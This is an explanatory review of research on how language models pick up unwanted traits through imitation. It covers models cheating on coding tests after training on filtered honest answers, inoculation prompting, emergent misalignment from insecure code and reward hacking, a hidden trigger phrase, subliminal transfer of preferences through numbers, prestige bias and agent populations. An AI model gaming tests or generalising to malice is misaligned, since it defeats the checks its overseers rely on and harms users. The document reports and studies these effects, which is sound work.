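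Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several tests each. One test was wrong, so an honest program would fail it. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They discarded the dishonest answers, checked the rest with another language model and by hand, and kept 146. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers without the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in during training, it cheated less than it had before training.

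The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest answers and included an intention to pass them in 32%. The researchers had filtered the answers by their final code, so this reasoning stayed in the training data.

Suppose a model thinks about how to satisfy the tests in 60% of its attempts when told to cheat and in 10% otherwise, and that it cheats only after such thoughts, 40% of the time. Of 100 attempts made when told to cheat, 24 are dishonest. Of the 76 honest ones, 36 contain such thoughts, or 47%. A model trained to imitate the honest attempts will therefore think about satisfying the tests 47% of the time, even without being told to cheat, instead of 10%. If those thoughts lead to cheating as often as before, its cheating rises from 4% to 19%, although it was trained only on honest answers.

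The same arithmetic fits Azarbal and colleagues' results from training other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more after the training, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before it, cheated less. In the example, a model that thought about the tests 80% of the time before training would do so 47% of the time afterwards, and its cheating would fall from 32% to 19%.

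The researchers did not confirm this explanation, which would require training a model on the same answers with the reasoning removed. They also tested only one kind of task, and they think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They report that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on only dishonest answers with it. This is their most striking comparison, but it is less secure. One reader objected that a model trained to cheat when told to may simply have learned to follow instructions, which would make it less likely to cheat when nobody asks.

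### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two research teams turned that idea into a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples that contain it, then leave the request out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two traits that always occurred together. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and used them on other subjects too. When the researchers added an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they asked for capitals instead, it later wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, because asking for Spanish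 also weakened the learning of capitals. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. People can discount a trait in a similar way. A boy who hears that Big Bruce shaves his head because of lice has less reason to think that shaving helps Bruce hunt.

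Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment in which the accompanying trait looks like a sign of quality. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings of restaurant reviews, from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 2 or lower. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. Ordinary training on this data reduced accuracy. Most of the loss was recovered when the researchers gave the model a well-chosen instruction during training to rate reviews that mentioned ambience higher.

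The remedy also worked on stronger forms of misbehaviour. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on coding answers that all cheated. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, so it could still learn to write working code from the cheating answers. In two other settings, most of the training instructions that said the user was right made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes, and most of those that asked for rude replies made a model trained on rude online arguments less rude.

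Small changes in wording can matter a great deal, as an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond" as if it was. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases, so testing for this is a useful way to choose them. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often fail to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the models refuse. The remedy may therefore be harder to apply to models that already have safety training. An instruction that fails the test can still be useful, since Wichers and colleagues' instructions helped with Qwen 2 even though none of them made the model cheat before training.

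Developers must also know roughly what they want to prevent. Tan and colleagues reduced the effect of a hidden trigger phrase with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", but one that mentioned no trigger was much less effective.

### From one bad habit to general misconduct

A model trained on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can also begin to misbehave in other ways, such as promoting hostile views about humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues reproduced it with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking. They also found it after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for badly played recorder solos, but not after training on popular tastes.

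Bad recorder music harms nobody, so the last result shows that even harmless examples can lead to wider misconduct. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats these examples as signs of ill will and shifts away from its usual helpful character. If so, it generalises from an action to the kind of person who would do it. Copying a successful person's lie could have the same effect on a human learner if he concludes that he is now a liar, but none of the experiments on people described so far tested this.

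In all three settings, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misconduct. The models kept the narrow habits, so the one trained on insecure code went on writing it. The researchers could also still bring out the wider misconduct with certain instructions, including simply telling the model that it writes insecure code. Inoculation therefore seems to make misconduct depend on the situation rather than remove it. Bandura similarly found that children learned an aggressor's acts even when seeing him punished stopped them from copying him.

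### Preferences hidden in numbers

In these cases, someone who read the training examples could have spotted the trait or a hint of it. In an experiment by Cloud and others (2025), a model picked up a trait from examples in which no reader could have spotted it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect with models that anyone can download.

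1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these replies. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as which animal it likes best.

The student often names the teacher's animal. One proposed explanation is that the probabilities of different words are entangled inside a network, so a change that makes "cat" more likely also changes which digits the network tends to write. A student that learns to reproduce those digits then becomes more likely to write "cat". This would work only if words and digits are entangled in the same way in the student and the teacher, so researchers expect the effect to depend on the two sharing a base model,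 the network from which their training started.

Azarbal and colleagues used this condition to check their result. Training other base models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers also made them cheat more than training that kept the instruction did, so subliminal learning cannot fully explain the result. It may still have contributed, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer is fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts a small add-on, whose capacity is called its rank. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. Each student received a short instruction about its identity both during training and when questioned.

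| Identity in training | Identity when questioned | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

All the students were Qwen models. A student trained under the name ChatGPT mentioned wolves almost every time under that name and almost never under its own name, Qwen. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network instead of an add-on, and a different model family, Llama 3.1, did not show it.

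These results support the claim in the paper's title, that subliminal learning is a by-product of the training method, for the downloadable models. The question is still open for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and others found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation prompting also reduces subliminal transfer.

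A villager can see the charm and try hunting without it, but a developer who inspects the numbers sees nothing to leave out. The researchers did not select the numbers for success, but a developer who selects good answers from a teacher model faces the same difficulty, because the developer's filter can't remove what it doesn't detect.

### Do language models defer to prestige?

Filtered imitation does not use anyone's reputation, but language models learn from text by people who do care about reputations. In an experiment in *Prestige over merit* (2025), a language model reviewed identical manuscripts attributed to different universities and judged their quality more favourably when the university was prestigious. The paper compares this to human peer review, where status also sways reviewers.

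*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same tendency in other judgements, most clearly in hiring and credit. The estimated effect of an institution's prestige was 0.297, about one and a half times the effect of its country. The effect of the origin suggested by a person's name was at most 0.094 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results do not establish the paper's conclusion that safety training has eliminated discrimination by name but not by institution. A small, uncertain effect may still be real, and only comparing models before and after safety training could show what the training did.

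These models judged work by prestige, but they did not copy anyone. Prestige would affect copying if developers used such a model to choose training examples. Writing from famous universities would then be chosen more often than equally good writing from elsewhere, and a system trained on it would also learn its stylistic habits.

Developers can also label training text with its source or a quality grade, then prompt the model for text that fits the best label. This works like return-conditioned imitation, with a reputation or a grade in place of the return. Suppose 80% of a respected journal's articles are accurate and 95% are formal, compared with 50% and 20% of blog posts. A model prompted for the journal's kind of text should become more accurate and more formal. But it can write formally even on subjects it learned little about in training, where its text would have the journal's tone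 without its reliability.

To find out whether a model has learned quality or style, researchers have to test it on examples that have one without the other. Wichers and colleagues did this with restaurant reviews, although they were not studying prestige. Their model could have used what each review said about the restaurant, but it relied on whether the review mentioned ambience. A model can evidently learn a superficial sign of quality even when better evidence is available. We should therefore expect a model trained on quality labels to learn whatever goes with those labels in the training data, and style is often the easiest part to learn.

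Language models can also take up tastes from one another. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models played characters who shopped in a marketplace for five days and went on first dates, where each could see what the other was wearing. Demand and prices rose for luxury goods such as Rolex watches, but in simulations without the dates, prices stayed flat and the characters bought fewer luxuries.

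The researchers got the same result with invented goods, so the models' knowledge of real brands cannot fully explain it. Purchases rose even more when the goods' starting prices were fixed, which suggests that social contact rather than high prices created the demand. But the models were also trained on a great deal of text about how fashions spread, so they may have been reproducing a familiar pattern even with invented goods. The effect also doesn't require a prestige bias, since a character might want whatever it sees on anyone, prestigious or not.

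### Agents that copy the highest earners

Other researchers have built populations of language-model agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own, and let the strategies of the successful spread. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each. In every round, one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double that amount. No two agents met twice, but givers could see how their partner had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again, for ten generations.

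Average wealth rose over the generations when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Copying high earners can support generosity in this game because agents who see that a partner has been stingy can give it less, so stingy agents do not always earn the most. Claude's improvement occurred in only three of five runs, though Vallinder and Hughes call it reliable. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The researchers suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, but five runs are too few to confirm this.

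It is also unclear whether selecting high earners caused the improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, generosity will rise even if the survivors are picked at random.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included such a lottery in a different experiment. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In one market, agents paid a fine for every wrong answer. In another, they paid for each token they wrote (a word or part of a word), and wrong answers cost nothing. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions they adapted from those of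 one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition, the lottery, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. The agents never learned how they were paid or whether their answers were right.

| What the market rewarded | Accuracy in rounds 1 and 25 | Tokens per answer in rounds 1 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Brevity | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
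| Nothing | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

In the second market, wrong answers spread as an accompanying trait. Nobody paid for them, but brief agents made more mistakes, and brief agents also lasted longer and left more copies. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer earned 100 units and paid 309 for each one, so it used up its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

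The wrong answers were harder to get rid of than the villagers' charm, because a language model that writes less also skips the steps that help it calculate. Across all the agents, accuracy and the length of what they wrote had a correlation of 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew about this link, and they point out that other links may be harder to predict.

In Vallinder and Hughes's random condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise is not statistically significant, but it could mean that rewriting alone produced much of the improvement in the market that rewarded accuracy. Rewriting alone can't explain the collapse in the other market, where accuracy fell.

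Later studies of cooperation disagree. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated two-player social dilemma. In a simulated population of 12 agents, starting with four of each kind, higher-earning strategies spread until one kind took over. Aggressive strategies won 2% to 27% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the request, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 cases, and neutral strategies, which also cooperated a great deal, won most often in the other two.

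The result was less encouraging when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and the simulation randomly reversed 10% of moves. Aggressive strategies then won 52% to 77% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so selection gave cooperation little help. The most cooperative model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, whereas the company's GPT-4o had come last in Vallinder and Hughes's game. A company's models therefore do not seem to keep the same rank across generations and games.

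Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger population in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, with 512 people who each let an AI assistant play for them. Each person chose one of three models and told it to be selfish or public-spirited. Each person then compared their results with a random peer's, and the more the peer had earned, the more likely they were to switch to the peer's choices. In three group games, including a public-goods game, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor.

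The conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's results may come partly from the games. In a repeated two-player game, an agent can punish a selfish partner by refusing to cooperate. In Willis and colleagues' games, agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so an agent that stopped cooperating hurt everyone. Group size matters too. In the public-goods game, where contributions again doubled in value, a contributor got back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so selfish assistants had a much larger advantage over contributors in the larger group.

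The people in this simulation could learn which model a successful peer used, what attitude the peer had asked for and how much the assistant had earned, but not how it had earned it. Selfishness could therefore spread among people who never saw how their own assistants treated others.
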